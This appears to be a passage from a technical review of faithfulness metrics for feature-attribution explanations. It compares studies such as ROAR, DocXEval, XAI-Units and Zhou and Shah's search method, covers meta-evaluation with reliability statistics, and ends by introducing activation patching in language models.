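Neither method removes the advantage of smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. They attribute the improvement to a bias toward blurry masks, which they found on three image datasets and with ROAD as well.

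*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that its method, InputIBA, scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR but matched it after InputIBA's maps were smoothed.

The preference for smooth maps may arise because neighbouring pixels are similar. When the isolated pixels highlighted by a scattered map are removed, a network can still recover much of their information from the pixels around them. Removing the whole regions highlighted by a smooth map takes away those surrounding pixels as well. This could also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both tend to remove whole objects. As with fixation maps, the effect of a change in blur can be mistaken for an improvement in the underlying method.

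### The best explanation for each metric

For a given model, input and metric, it is possible to work out or search for the explanation with the best score. For infidelity, a least-squares fit gives the answer. It chooses the scores φ that best predict the output changes from the perturbations:

φ = (average of I × Iᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of I × [s(x) − s(x − I)])

The feature ranking depends on the choice of perturbations. In the three-feature model, removing one feature at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, so feature 3 ranks first. Removing each feature with probability one half gives about 0.34, 0.34 and −0.01, so feature 3 ranks last. Its score is negative because the fit overestimates the effect of removing only one of the other two features, and a negative score for feature 3 offsets part of that error.

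Infidelity also penalises a map for having the wrong scale. If the program removes one feature at a time, the scores 0, 0 and 1 have an infidelity of 0.27, even though their order is right. A map of zeros does far better, with an infidelity of 0.003.

Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion achieves the best possible score on two other metrics. The first is deletion rank correlation, the Spearman correlation between each feature's score and the drop in the model's output when that feature alone is removed. The second is how often removing the top-scoring word changes the predicted label. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, since occlusion uses that drop as the feature's score.

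*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests brute-force search as a best-case baseline for deletion tests, and notes that the search result is itself a valid explanation. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also treats finding a good explanation as a search for the one with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

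Zhou and Shah tested such a search on a film review classifier. Their program searches for a word ranking with high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. It builds rankings one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Share of words removed before the label changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
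| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 41% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72% |

When the search kept only one partial ranking at each step, it still beat LIME on both target metrics and took 0.38 seconds per text instead of 4.75. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts these metrics would use a method that is not designed to optimise them.

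One possible answer is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The search might exploit quirks in how the model responds to mangled sentences, but Zhou and Shah found little sign of this. The search also ranked first on the metric in the last column, which it had not optimised, though that metric relies on the same kind of removal.

A stronger check is to plant the evidence oneself. Zhou and Shah randomised the labels and inserted sentences that revealed them, so the model had to rely on those sentences. When only one class had inserted sentences, the search was the most precise at finding the inserted words (0.92, against 0.84 for LIME). When both classes had them, it was less precise than LIME (0.67 against 0.72). They suggest that removing words does not produce an input of the other class, so the search can miss what separates the two. The explanation that scores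 best on these metrics is therefore not always the best at finding the true evidence.

### Optimising the insertion and deletion areas

Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, applies the same idea to images. Searching over every pixel would take too long, so they trained a second network to rank the pixels. At each training step, the program picks a random number k, keeps the top k pixels, fills the rest with black, blur or noise, and measures the original classifier's confidence. A smooth approximation of the top-k selection lets the second network learn from the result.

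On 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, Ra-NEM had the highest average difference between insertion and deletion areas, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It took 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 for RISE. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Optimising for a metric during training does not guarantee the best score on a new image, because the network predicts a ranking instead of searching for one.

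Ra-NEM also optimises less than its description suggests. Møller and colleagues argue that the insertion and deletion areas add up to one when both use the same fill-in value, so optimising one optimises the other. This is true of their deletion formula, which removes the least important pixels first, but not of the usual deletion curve. In the three-feature model, the order 1, 3, 2 gives the largest insertion area but the worst deletion area in the table. Ra-NEM's training rewards keeping the top pixels but doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

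Like Zhou and Shah's search, Ra-NEM produces only a ranking. Its scores do not measure how much each pixel matters, so faithfulness correlation and infidelity would not be suitable tests for it.

### Whether the fixation repair carries over

Research on fixation models resolved many reversals by deriving a separate map for each metric from one probability density. This works because the density predicts where people will look, which determines the fixation model's best map for every metric. The same method does not work for attribution maps, which have no such density behind them. Most explanation methods produce only a map, which does not specify what the explained model would do with every possible combination of features.

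Each metric has a best map, which depends on the model being explained, the input and the details of the test, not on the explanation method. If every method produced that map, they would all get the same score and the benchmark could not distinguish between them.

Methods that build a simpler copy of the model allow a partial repair. LIME's linear model, for example, predicts an output for any combination of features. If the effects in the copy simply add up, as they do in a linear model, the same order is best for deletion and insertion. A copy that included interactions between features could yield a different ranking for each metric, as a fixation model does. For the three-feature model, it could give the order 1, 3, 2 for insertion and 1, 2, 3 for deletion. The benchmark would then compare the copies instead of the maps that users see.

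Even for one metric, a single ranking may not give the best set of features at every size. In the three-feature model, the best single feature for comprehensiveness is 3, but the best pair is 1 and 2. No ranking can put feature 3 first and have 1 and 2 as its top two. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that a single map assumes the best set of each size contains the best smaller sets, and that this assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

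A map may also be meant to answer a question that the test does not cover. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur shared by both breeds can help answer the first question but not the second. Ordinary deletion and insertion track the score of a single class, so they test only answers to the first question.

### Three choices behind a faithfulness metric

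Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect such disagreements, because the phrase "accurately represents the model's behaviour" leaves open what an explanation means. Naming feature 1 could mean that the output depends on it or that it is enough to support the output. They break a metric down into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each result, and how to aggregate the assessments. They describe eight metrics this way, six of which appear here.

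| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | the input after random changes | squared error in predicting the change in score | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | the input without random sets of features | actual drop, paired with the sum of the scores | Pearson correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the selected features | drop in score | one comparison |
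| Sufficiency | the input with only the selected features | how much of the score remains | one comparison |
| Deletion | the input without the top k features, for several k | drop in score | mean |
| Insertion | the input with only the top k features, for several k | score | mean |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in both their comparisons and their assessments. Comprehensiveness and deletion differ only in how many sets of features they remove.

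Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all reverse one another's rankings of explanations. In their example, infidelity uses single-feature removals, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features. The model has four features and scores 20 when all are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 12, only feature 2 by 3, only feature 3 by 2, and only feature 4 by 1. The model scores 1 with only features 1 and 2, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4.

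| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation comes out best on each metric. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features preserves almost none of the model's score. The metrics disagree even though the model is well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

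### Choosing a metric for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should depend on what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send when it denies someone credit, which must accurately state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a Shapley-type method, which divides the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant among several factors. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

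The notice should explain why the application was denied instead of approved, and help the applicant see where it fell short. Both purposes are reasons to choose a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

Factors that act together are harder to deal with. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley-type method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named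 in the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but bring back the redundancy problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice gives grounds for choosing a reference but not for deciding how to treat joint effects. They do not examine the choices of assessment and aggregation for this case, so their framework narrows the options but does not determine a metric.

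### The case that some metrics are faulty

Other researchers see some of the disagreement as a sign of bad measurement. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that concluded some faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls the assumption about distributions one of pixel flipping's "most fatal flaws", because the model's score can fall when an input is unfamiliar as well as when information is lost.

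The clearest example of a faulty metric is insertion rank correlation, which measures how steadily the model's score rises as a program adds words from least to most important. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, random explanations scored highest at 0.60, ahead of SHAP at 0.46 and LIME at 0.34. This happens because a good explanation gives its lowest ranks to words that count against the prediction, such as "boring" in a positive review. Adding those words first lowers the model's score before it rises, which reduces the correlation. A random order mixes these words with ones that support the prediction, so the score rises more steadily.

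When features are redundant, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree because they address different questions, both of them reasonable, but it is hard to think of a purpose for which a random explanation should score best. Shanklin and colleagues' framework does not by itself separate these two cases. Insertion rank correlation appears to meet its formal conditions, with the top-ranked sets as comparisons and a rank correlation as the aggregation. Writing a metric in the framework's form shows the choices behind it, but someone still has to check whether the metric rewards explanations that contain no information about the model.

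Shanklin and colleagues say that the choice of fill-in value may be part of the definition of faithfulness in one setting and a source of measurement error in another. A lender may have good reason to compare an applicant with one particular reference. There is usually no such reason for covering part of a photograph with a grey square, and Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that much of the resulting drop in accuracy can come from the square itself, because unfamiliar inputs are harder to classify.

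## How far faithfulness metrics agree and how they are tested

Faithfulness metrics may disagree because they measure different things or because some of them are faulty. To find out which, researchers apply many metrics to the same explanations and compare how the metrics rank them. They also test the metrics themselves, which is called meta-evaluation.

### Explanations for document models

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness, to 13 attribution methods. They used these methods to explain four models on eight datasets of documents such as forms, receipts and scientific papers. The models classified documents, labelled individual words or answered questions.

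Five of the faithfulness metrics ranked the methods similarly: two areas computed by removing features in order of importance, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, and the faithfulness estimate, which correlates each feature's score with the drop in the model's output from removing that feature. Sensitivity-n had correlations of about 0.5–0.65 with these five. Monotonicity correlation correlated weakly with the faithfulness estimate alone, while infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with any other metric.

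The monotonicity metric adds features from least to most important and scores an explanation 1 if the output rises at every step, and 0 otherwise. Saifullah and colleagues found that most explanations scored 0, because a little noise can break the pattern. A correct explanation can score 0 even without noise. Suppose a model's output is 3a + 2b − c and all three features equal 1, so the correct importance scores are 3, 2 and −1. Adding c first lowers the output from 0 to −1, so the explanation scores 0.

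Infidelity was almost the same for every method except the two based on attention, possibly because the version used compares the whole input with random noise. This version mainly tests whether a method's feature scores add up to the total change in output, and reveals little about which features matter.

Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. However, the metrics removed the same groups of features as the attribution methods and used the same fill-in values, which could favor any method that works by removing features. That cannot be the whole explanation, because raw attention also ranked near the top without removing anything, and KernelSHAP did poorly even though it removes features.

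Methods with high faithfulness scores could also give different answers about what the models relied on. On one dataset of scanned documents, raw attention and occlusion attributed the classifications mainly to the page image, while Integrated Gradients attributed them mainly to the text. All three methods were among the top four for faithfulness.

### Two metrics on tabular data

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 32 datasets and three kinds of classifier. Two of its five metrics, the faithfulness estimate and Selectivity, measured faithfulness. Selectivity is a deletion test in which lower scores are better. The paper grouped the results by the classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it predicts. The table shows four of the ten groups and includes only samples that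 all three classifiers predicted correctly.

| F1 score | Faithfulness estimate: LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation | Selectivity: LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–65% | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.523 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| 70–75% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| 85–90% | −0.08 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.548 | 0.563 | 0.542 |
| 95–100% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.299 | 0.291 | 0.280 |

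KernelSHAP beats LIME on the faithfulness estimate in all ten groups, but LIME beats KernelSHAP on Selectivity in eight of them. The Selectivity differences are small, with the best and worst methods never more than 0.041 apart, so the reversal is weak evidence that LIME is better at anything. It does show that KernelSHAP's clear lead on the faithfulness estimate disappears on Selectivity.

Feature ablation leads on the faithfulness estimate by a wide margin, often scoring 0.98 or higher. As Pereira and colleagues point out, the method and the metric work in similar ways. Feature ablation scores each feature by removing it and recording the drop in output. If the metric removes features one at a time with the same fill-in value, it correlates those drops with themselves, and the result is 1 whatever the model does. In the earlier three-feature example, where features 1 and 2 can replace each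 other, feature ablation would get a perfect score while assigning both features zero importance. Feature ablation also comes first on Selectivity in nine of the ten groups, but by margins too small to justify calling it far more faithful.

### Earlier studies of image explanations

Researchers had found this kind of disagreement several years earlier. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, who borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. According to the 2022 paper, Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the order in which pixels were removed and on what replaced them, and that metrics all meant to measure accuracy did not seem to measure the same thing.

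Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 methods, 13 metrics and eight image datasets, and again found mostly low correlations between metrics. On larger photographs, the methods that produce coarse maps (Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP) did well on different metrics from those that produce fine-grained maps (DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients). On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored better than DeepSHAP on most metrics but clearly worse on two, including IROF, which removes whole segments of an image.

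The dataset could also change how the methods ranked. DeepSHAP, a slower, Shapley-based version of DeepLIFT, scored better than DeepLIFT on about 60–80% of ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but scored worse on most images of handwritten digits.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics, six of which measure faithfulness. They used the metrics to score nine attribution methods and three dummy explanations, which are maps made without using the model. They tested two networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, and no pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three tests. On ImageNet, the two faithfulness metrics that agreed most were faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate, with Kendall correlations of 0.82 for one network and 0.73 for the other.

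Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a larger benchmark with 17 methods and 20 metrics. They used nine datasets of images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. These are some of the faithfulness ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

| Metric | Occlusion | LRP attention | DeepSHAP | LIME |
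|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 16 | 5 | 14 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| IROF | 5 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| ROAD | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Deletion | 15 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 1 | 5 | 17 |

Occlusion ranks third on region perturbation and sixteenth on pixel flipping. Klein and colleagues explain that region perturbation covers parts of the image much as occlusion does. If the regions have the same size and do not overlap, the metric repeats occlusion's own calculation. Pixel flipping and deletion remove pixels in small steps, which puts occlusion at a disadvantage because occlusion cannot distinguish the pixels within a region.

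LRP attention, which filters a transformer's attention weights by their relevance to the predicted class, varies in rank from first to sixteenth. It works only on transformers, while most of the other methods were also scored on two convolutional networks, so the architecture may account for part of its rank.

Some methods' ranks vary less than this. Ranks assigned at random from 1 to 17 would have a standard deviation of 4.9. Across all 11 faithfulness metrics, the standard deviation of a method's rank is 5.1 for occlusion and 6.0 for LRP attention, but only 3.1 for DeepSHAP and 2.9 for LIME. LIME ranks poorly on these images fairly consistently, while occlusion has no consistent rank.

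### What the correlations compare

The five studies differ in size and in what they correlate.

| Study | Attribution methods | Faithfulness metrics | All metrics | Model types | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gevaert and colleagues | 14 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| Stassin and colleagues | 9, plus 3 dummies | 6 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Klein and colleagues | 17 | 11 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Saifullah and colleagues | 13 | 9 | 17 | 4 | 8 |
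| Pereira and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 32 |

Stassin and colleagues averaged each method's scores over 2,000 images and correlated the averages, which tests whether two metrics rank the methods alike. Gevaert and colleagues calculated a correlation for each method separately and then averaged the correlations. This tests whether the same images score high on both metrics.

The difference may explain an apparent contradiction about fill-in values. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found that deletion scores using a constant colour had a correlation of 0.87 with scores using blur and 0.85 with scores using random values, and concluded that different fill-in values provide largely redundant information. Stassin and colleagues found that changing the fill-in value could reduce the Kendall correlation between two sets of pixel-flipping results to below 0.2, meaning that at least 40% of method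 pairs changed places. Both results can be true because a photograph that a network barely recognises may lose its class score quickly under any fill-in value, which raises the correlation across images without keeping the methods in the same order.

Metrics with the same name can also differ. Klein and colleagues, for example, use "sufficiency" for a check of whether images with the same attribution map get the same predicted label, whereas the name usually refers to a removal test. Gevaert and colleagues define Sensitivity-n with almost the same formula as faithfulness correlation. In *DocXEval*, lower values of Sensitivity-n are better, so that version must be calculated differently, which may be why it correlated only moderately with the other metrics.

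### Different properties, noise or a shared flaw

Low correlations have at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

Two metrics may disagree because they measure different properties, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency can when features are redundant. If this is the cause, the disagreement should shrink on models that sum the separate effects of their features, and grow as a researcher adds redundancy. Disagreement that persists on a purely additive model needs another explanation.

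Noise can hide agreement between metrics that measure the same property. Psychometrics has a formula for this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. If half the variation in each metric is noise, two metrics that measure exactly the same thing will have a correlation of only 0.5. Repeating a measurement on the same image and map shows how much noise there is. If noise is the cause of low correlations between metrics, those correlations should rise as the researcher takes more samples.

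Gevaert and colleagues tested Sensitivity-n by repeating it 100 times on each of 256 images. The metric removes 100 random sets of pixels, a very small sample of the possible sets in an image with about 50,000 pixels. Their own version, which removes segments instead of single pixels, was much less noisy on large images, so at least part of Sensitivity-n's disagreement with other metrics was probably noise.

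Noise between images is less likely to explain Stassin and colleagues' results, because averages over 2,000 images should be fairly stable. Such noise matters more when methods have nearly equal scores. All the attribution methods had very similar average ranks on VGG-16, one of the networks they tested. Saifullah and colleagues likewise found that many differences between methods were not statistically significant.

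The third possibility is that a metric favors some methods because it shares a flaw or mechanism with them. If so, changing the shared mechanism should remove their advantage. Occlusion's fall from third on region perturbation to sixteenth on pixel flipping fits this prediction, but it also fits the first explanation, since finding important regions and important pixels are different tasks. A better test would average every method's scores over the same regions before applying either metric. If occlusion still did much better when the metric used occlusion's own regions and fill-in value, the shared mechanism would be the likely cause.

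In *DocXEval*, Saifullah and colleagues took this averaging step by combining all scores into whole words and image patches. This removed most differences in how fine-grained the maps were, and five of their metrics agreed strongly. The result resembles research on fixation models, where differences in blur and scale caused many of the reversals. However, the documents, models and methods also differed from those in the image studies, so the averaging may not have produced the agreement.

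Metrics can also agree because they share an error. All five metrics removed features and used the same fill-in values, so if those values produced inputs that confused the models, the error would affect all five and might make them agree. Saifullah and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing, for each kind of input, the fill-in value that reduced accuracy least. They reasoned that any extra loss was more likely to come from unfamiliar inputs than from missing information. In Klein and colleagues' results, ROAD, which was designed to make removed pixels harder to detect, correlated negatively with pixel flipping and deletion. Adding more metrics similar to pixel flipping would have increased the overall agreement without making the results more accurate.

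### Consistency across images

One form of meta-evaluation asks whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Tomsett and colleagues' approach treats the images as judges and the methods as the people being judged. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the judges agree:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It is 1 if every image produces the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are random and negative if they systematically conflict.

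Suppose a faithfulness metric ranks three methods A, B, C on two images and A, C, B on a third. For complete rankings, disagreement is the average squared difference between pairs of ranks. Method A has the same rank on all three images, so its disagreement is 0. B has ranks 2, 2 and 3. Two of its three pairs of ranks differ by 1, so its disagreement is 2/3, and the same is true of C. Averaging over the three methods gives an observed disagreement of 0.44. The disagreement expected by chance is the average over all pairs of the nine ranks, regardless of method, which is 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70.

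Gevaert and colleagues found that most metrics had low alphas, especially on larger images, and that insertion was among the least consistent. Impact Coverage had the highest alphas. It adds a patch designed to change the image's predicted class, then checks whether the attribution map highlights the patch. The segmented version of Sensitivity-n had a higher alpha than the original on large images. In an example of choosing metrics for ImageNet, they discarded those with an alpha below 0.3.

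A low alpha does not make a ranking over a whole dataset unreliable. Psychometrics has a formula, known as Spearman–Brown, for the reliability of an average over k judges:

reliability of the average = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.1 and 256 images, the average ranking would have a reliability of about 0.97, assuming that the images' errors are independent. It would be stable even though the ranking on any one image would be nearly useless. Alpha therefore matters most to someone who wants to choose the best explanation for a single image.

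A metric can have a high alpha without being valid. For example, a metric that scored maps only by their smoothness could rank the methods identically on every image, and so have an alpha of 1, without measuring faithfulness.

### Real and dummy explanations

A faithfulness metric should also give real explanations better scores than maps that contain no information about the model. Stassin and colleagues tested this with three such maps: random values, a blob in the centre of the image, and the output of a Sobel filter, which highlights edges. No faithfulness metric ranked all three poorly on every model and dataset. Pixel flipping and Selectivity ranked the random map well for ResNet-50. Monotonicity ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another, even though the researchers had replaced its yes-or-no result with a percentage.

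The random map's good score is the clearest failure. A central blob or an edge map might identify important pixels better than a poor attribution method, because photographed objects are often near the centre and classifiers can use edges, but random values could do so only by chance. The random map probably scores well because removing scattered pixels leaves black dots all over the image, which can confuse the network.

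Gevaert and colleagues compared every method with a random map on every metric. On small greyscale images, most methods did significantly better than random on nearly every metric. On larger photographs, the result depended much more on the metric. When an established method fails to beat a random map, either the method or the metric may be at fault. The metric is more likely to be at fault if many unrelated methods fail on it, as they did on insertion rank correlation in Zhou and Shah's experiment.

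Dummy explanations can also expose flaws in other kinds of metric. A random map does well on the randomisation test because it is different every time, which supports Binder and colleagues' warning about noisy maps. Among the metrics for stability under small input changes, the Local Lipschitz Estimate ranked the Sobel filter among the best methods, although Stassin and colleagues expected it to be unstable. Average Sensitivity and Max Sensitivity correctly ranked the central blob best because it never changes, which shows why stability cannot replace faithfulness.

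### Harmless and harmful changes

Researchers can also test a metric by making one change that should not affect its results and another that should. They first score a set of explanations, make a harmless change and score them again. The scores and ranking should stay nearly the same. The researchers then damage the explanations, for example by shuffling some of their values, and check that the scores fall by more than they varied under the harmless change. A metric needs to pass both parts, because one that gives every explanation the same score would pass only the first.

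If the fill-in value is only a technical setting, changing it should barely affect a metric's ranking. Stassin and colleagues tested six faithfulness metrics with black, white, random values and a uniform patch. Selectivity, which removes patches, kept nearly the same ranking, with Kendall correlations above 0.85. The other five were less stable, and pixel flipping and monotonicity had some correlations below 0.2. Selectivity passes this test but fails the test with a random map, so a metric can resist one kind of change and still be unsound.

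The fill-in value also changed how far metrics agreed with each other. Pixel flipping and monotonicity had a strong negative correlation (−0.67) when the fill-in was white, but almost no correlation (−0.01) when it was a uniform patch.

Klein and colleagues found that saving maps at 32-bit instead of 64-bit precision could affect their scores, sometimes turning whole maps into zeros or producing invalid scores.

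Song and colleagues found that smoothing a finished attribution map often improves its ROAR score, so ROAR does poorly on the second part of the test.

### Image grids with a known answer

Most of these tests can show that a metric is unreliable, but not that it measures faithfulness. To show that, researchers need a case where they know the right answer. One approach is to combine several images and ask which contains the evidence for a class.

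Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used grids of four photographs, two from the target class and two from other classes. They assumed that positive scores should fall on the two target photographs and negative scores on the others. Each score then counts as one of four kinds:

- true positive: a positive score on a target photograph
- false positive: a positive score on another photograph
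- true negative: a negative score on another photograph
- false negative: a negative score on a target photograph

Adding up the sizes of the scores of each kind gives familiar measures such as precision and specificity:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

Precision and specificity can still rank explanations differently. Suppose one map has 90 units of true positives, 30 of false positives and 1 of true negatives. Its precision is 0.75, but its specificity is only 0.03. A second map with 60 units of true positives, 40 of false positives and 40 of true negatives has lower precision (0.60) but higher specificity (0.50). In tests by Fresz and colleagues, B-cos, a type of network that produces its own explanations, had high precision but very low specificity because it gave hardly any negative scores.

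On ResNet-50, precision ranked eight methods fairly consistently, with an alpha of 0.88 for grids of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for 10,000 ImageNet grids. On VGG11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6. The other measures had alphas between 0.49 and 0.85 on ImageNet for the methods with negative scores. These measures are therefore more reliable than many removal tests, but they usually disagreed with each other on how the methods ranked.

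The known answer also depends on the classifier. Grids of two similar breeds of mountain dog had much lower precision than grids of cats and cars, probably because the breeds share many features. If the model uses fur to identify both breeds, a faithful map should highlight it on both dogs. A low score may therefore result from a poor explanation or from a model that cannot tell the classes apart.

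The test is also easy to cheat. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map highlighting only one pixel, on the right photograph, scores perfectly. Such a map reveals almost nothing about what the model used within that photograph.

### Models built to have a known answer

Researchers can also build a model whose workings they know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand. One network computes a weighted sum, and others contain features that interact, cancel one another or have no effect on the prediction.

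They used these networks to test attribution methods, but the same networks could test a metric. The researcher would use the metric to score the correct attribution and several wrong ones, then check which scored best. A metric should at least pass this test on the weighted sum, where each feature's correct score is its weight times its value, measured from a baseline of zero. Faithfulness correlation and single-feature infidelity with the same baseline would both give these scores a perfect result. Monotonicity can fail, as in the example with 3a + 2b − c.

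Zhou and Shah used planted sentences in a more realistic test of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Explanations optimised for these metrics found the planted words more precisely than LIME in one version of the test, but less precisely in the other.

Tests with known answers can also reveal software errors. On a network with irrelevant features, DeepLIFT should have had no error, but its average error was 62.9 in a popular program. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied at the wrong point, and correcting it reduced the error to 0. Without a known answer, the result could have been mistaken for ordinary disagreement between methods.

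Knowing how a model works does not always determine one correct set of attribution scores. If a network outputs 1 when either of two features is present, and both are, its designer still has to decide how to divide the credit. Lee and colleagues define the correct attribution by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, and recording the effect, which favors methods that use the same reference. Known-answer tests are therefore better at showing that a metric rewards the wrong features than at determining which of two reasonable definitions of faithfulness is right.

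### Whether built models resemble trained ones

The main objection to built models is that success on them may not carry over to networks trained on real data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of their results support it. They trained ordinary networks on the same artificial data and compared the errors. In this table, one feature can cancel the effect of another, and lower errors are better:

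| Attribution method | Built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Shapley value sampling is clearly best on the built network. On the trained network, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients do slightly better, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the built network reduces the gradient to zero, so gradient methods miss both features. Training probably spreads the same behaviour over many neurons, so some gradient remains. A benchmark with only the built network would have exaggerated the weakness of gradient methods.

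They give three replies. First, building a model is the only way to guarantee that it behaves as intended. Second, the behaviours are modelled on real problems, such as a medical reading that means something different after a patient has taken a drug. Third, they include trained networks for comparison. These networks give the most direct evidence about transfer, but including them weakens the first reply, because a trained network may learn the task imperfectly. A method that reports the network's actual reasoning would then be marked wrong.

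A compromise is to train an ordinary model to have one known behaviour. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. They made two versions, one of which responded more reliably. Feature ablation scored 1.00 on the more reliable version and 0.08 on the other, but the five methods they tested ranked in the same order on both.

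This model is closer to those people use, and the agreement between its two versions is encouraging. But the test suits feature ablation particularly well, because removing the trigger word stops the fixed response. The trigger would be harder to find with feature ablation if either of two words could produce the response.

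## Metric choice when explaining the internals of language models

An attribution map for a text shows which words mattered to a language model's output, but not which parts of the model processed them. To find those parts, researchers replace a component's activation, the numbers it computes for a particular input, and measure how the output changes. The component may be a layer or an attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. As in a removal test, the result depends on what they replace the activation with and how they measure the change.

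### Activation patching and circuits

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure, activation patching, as three runs of the model:

- In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a program saves the activations.
- In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in".
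- In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the program gives one component its saved activation from the clean run.

If the patched model answers "Paris", that component matters to the answer. Repeating this for every component produces something like an attribution map of the model itself. Researchers keep the important components, or the connections between them (edges), as a circuit. To test a circuit, they usually run the clean prompt, replace everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the original behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness.

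### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers measure the effect of a patch in three main ways:

- Probability: the rise in the correct answer's probability.
- Logit difference: the rise in the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit. Researchers often divide this by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery.
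- KL divergence: how much closer the patch brings all the output probabilities to those of the clean run.

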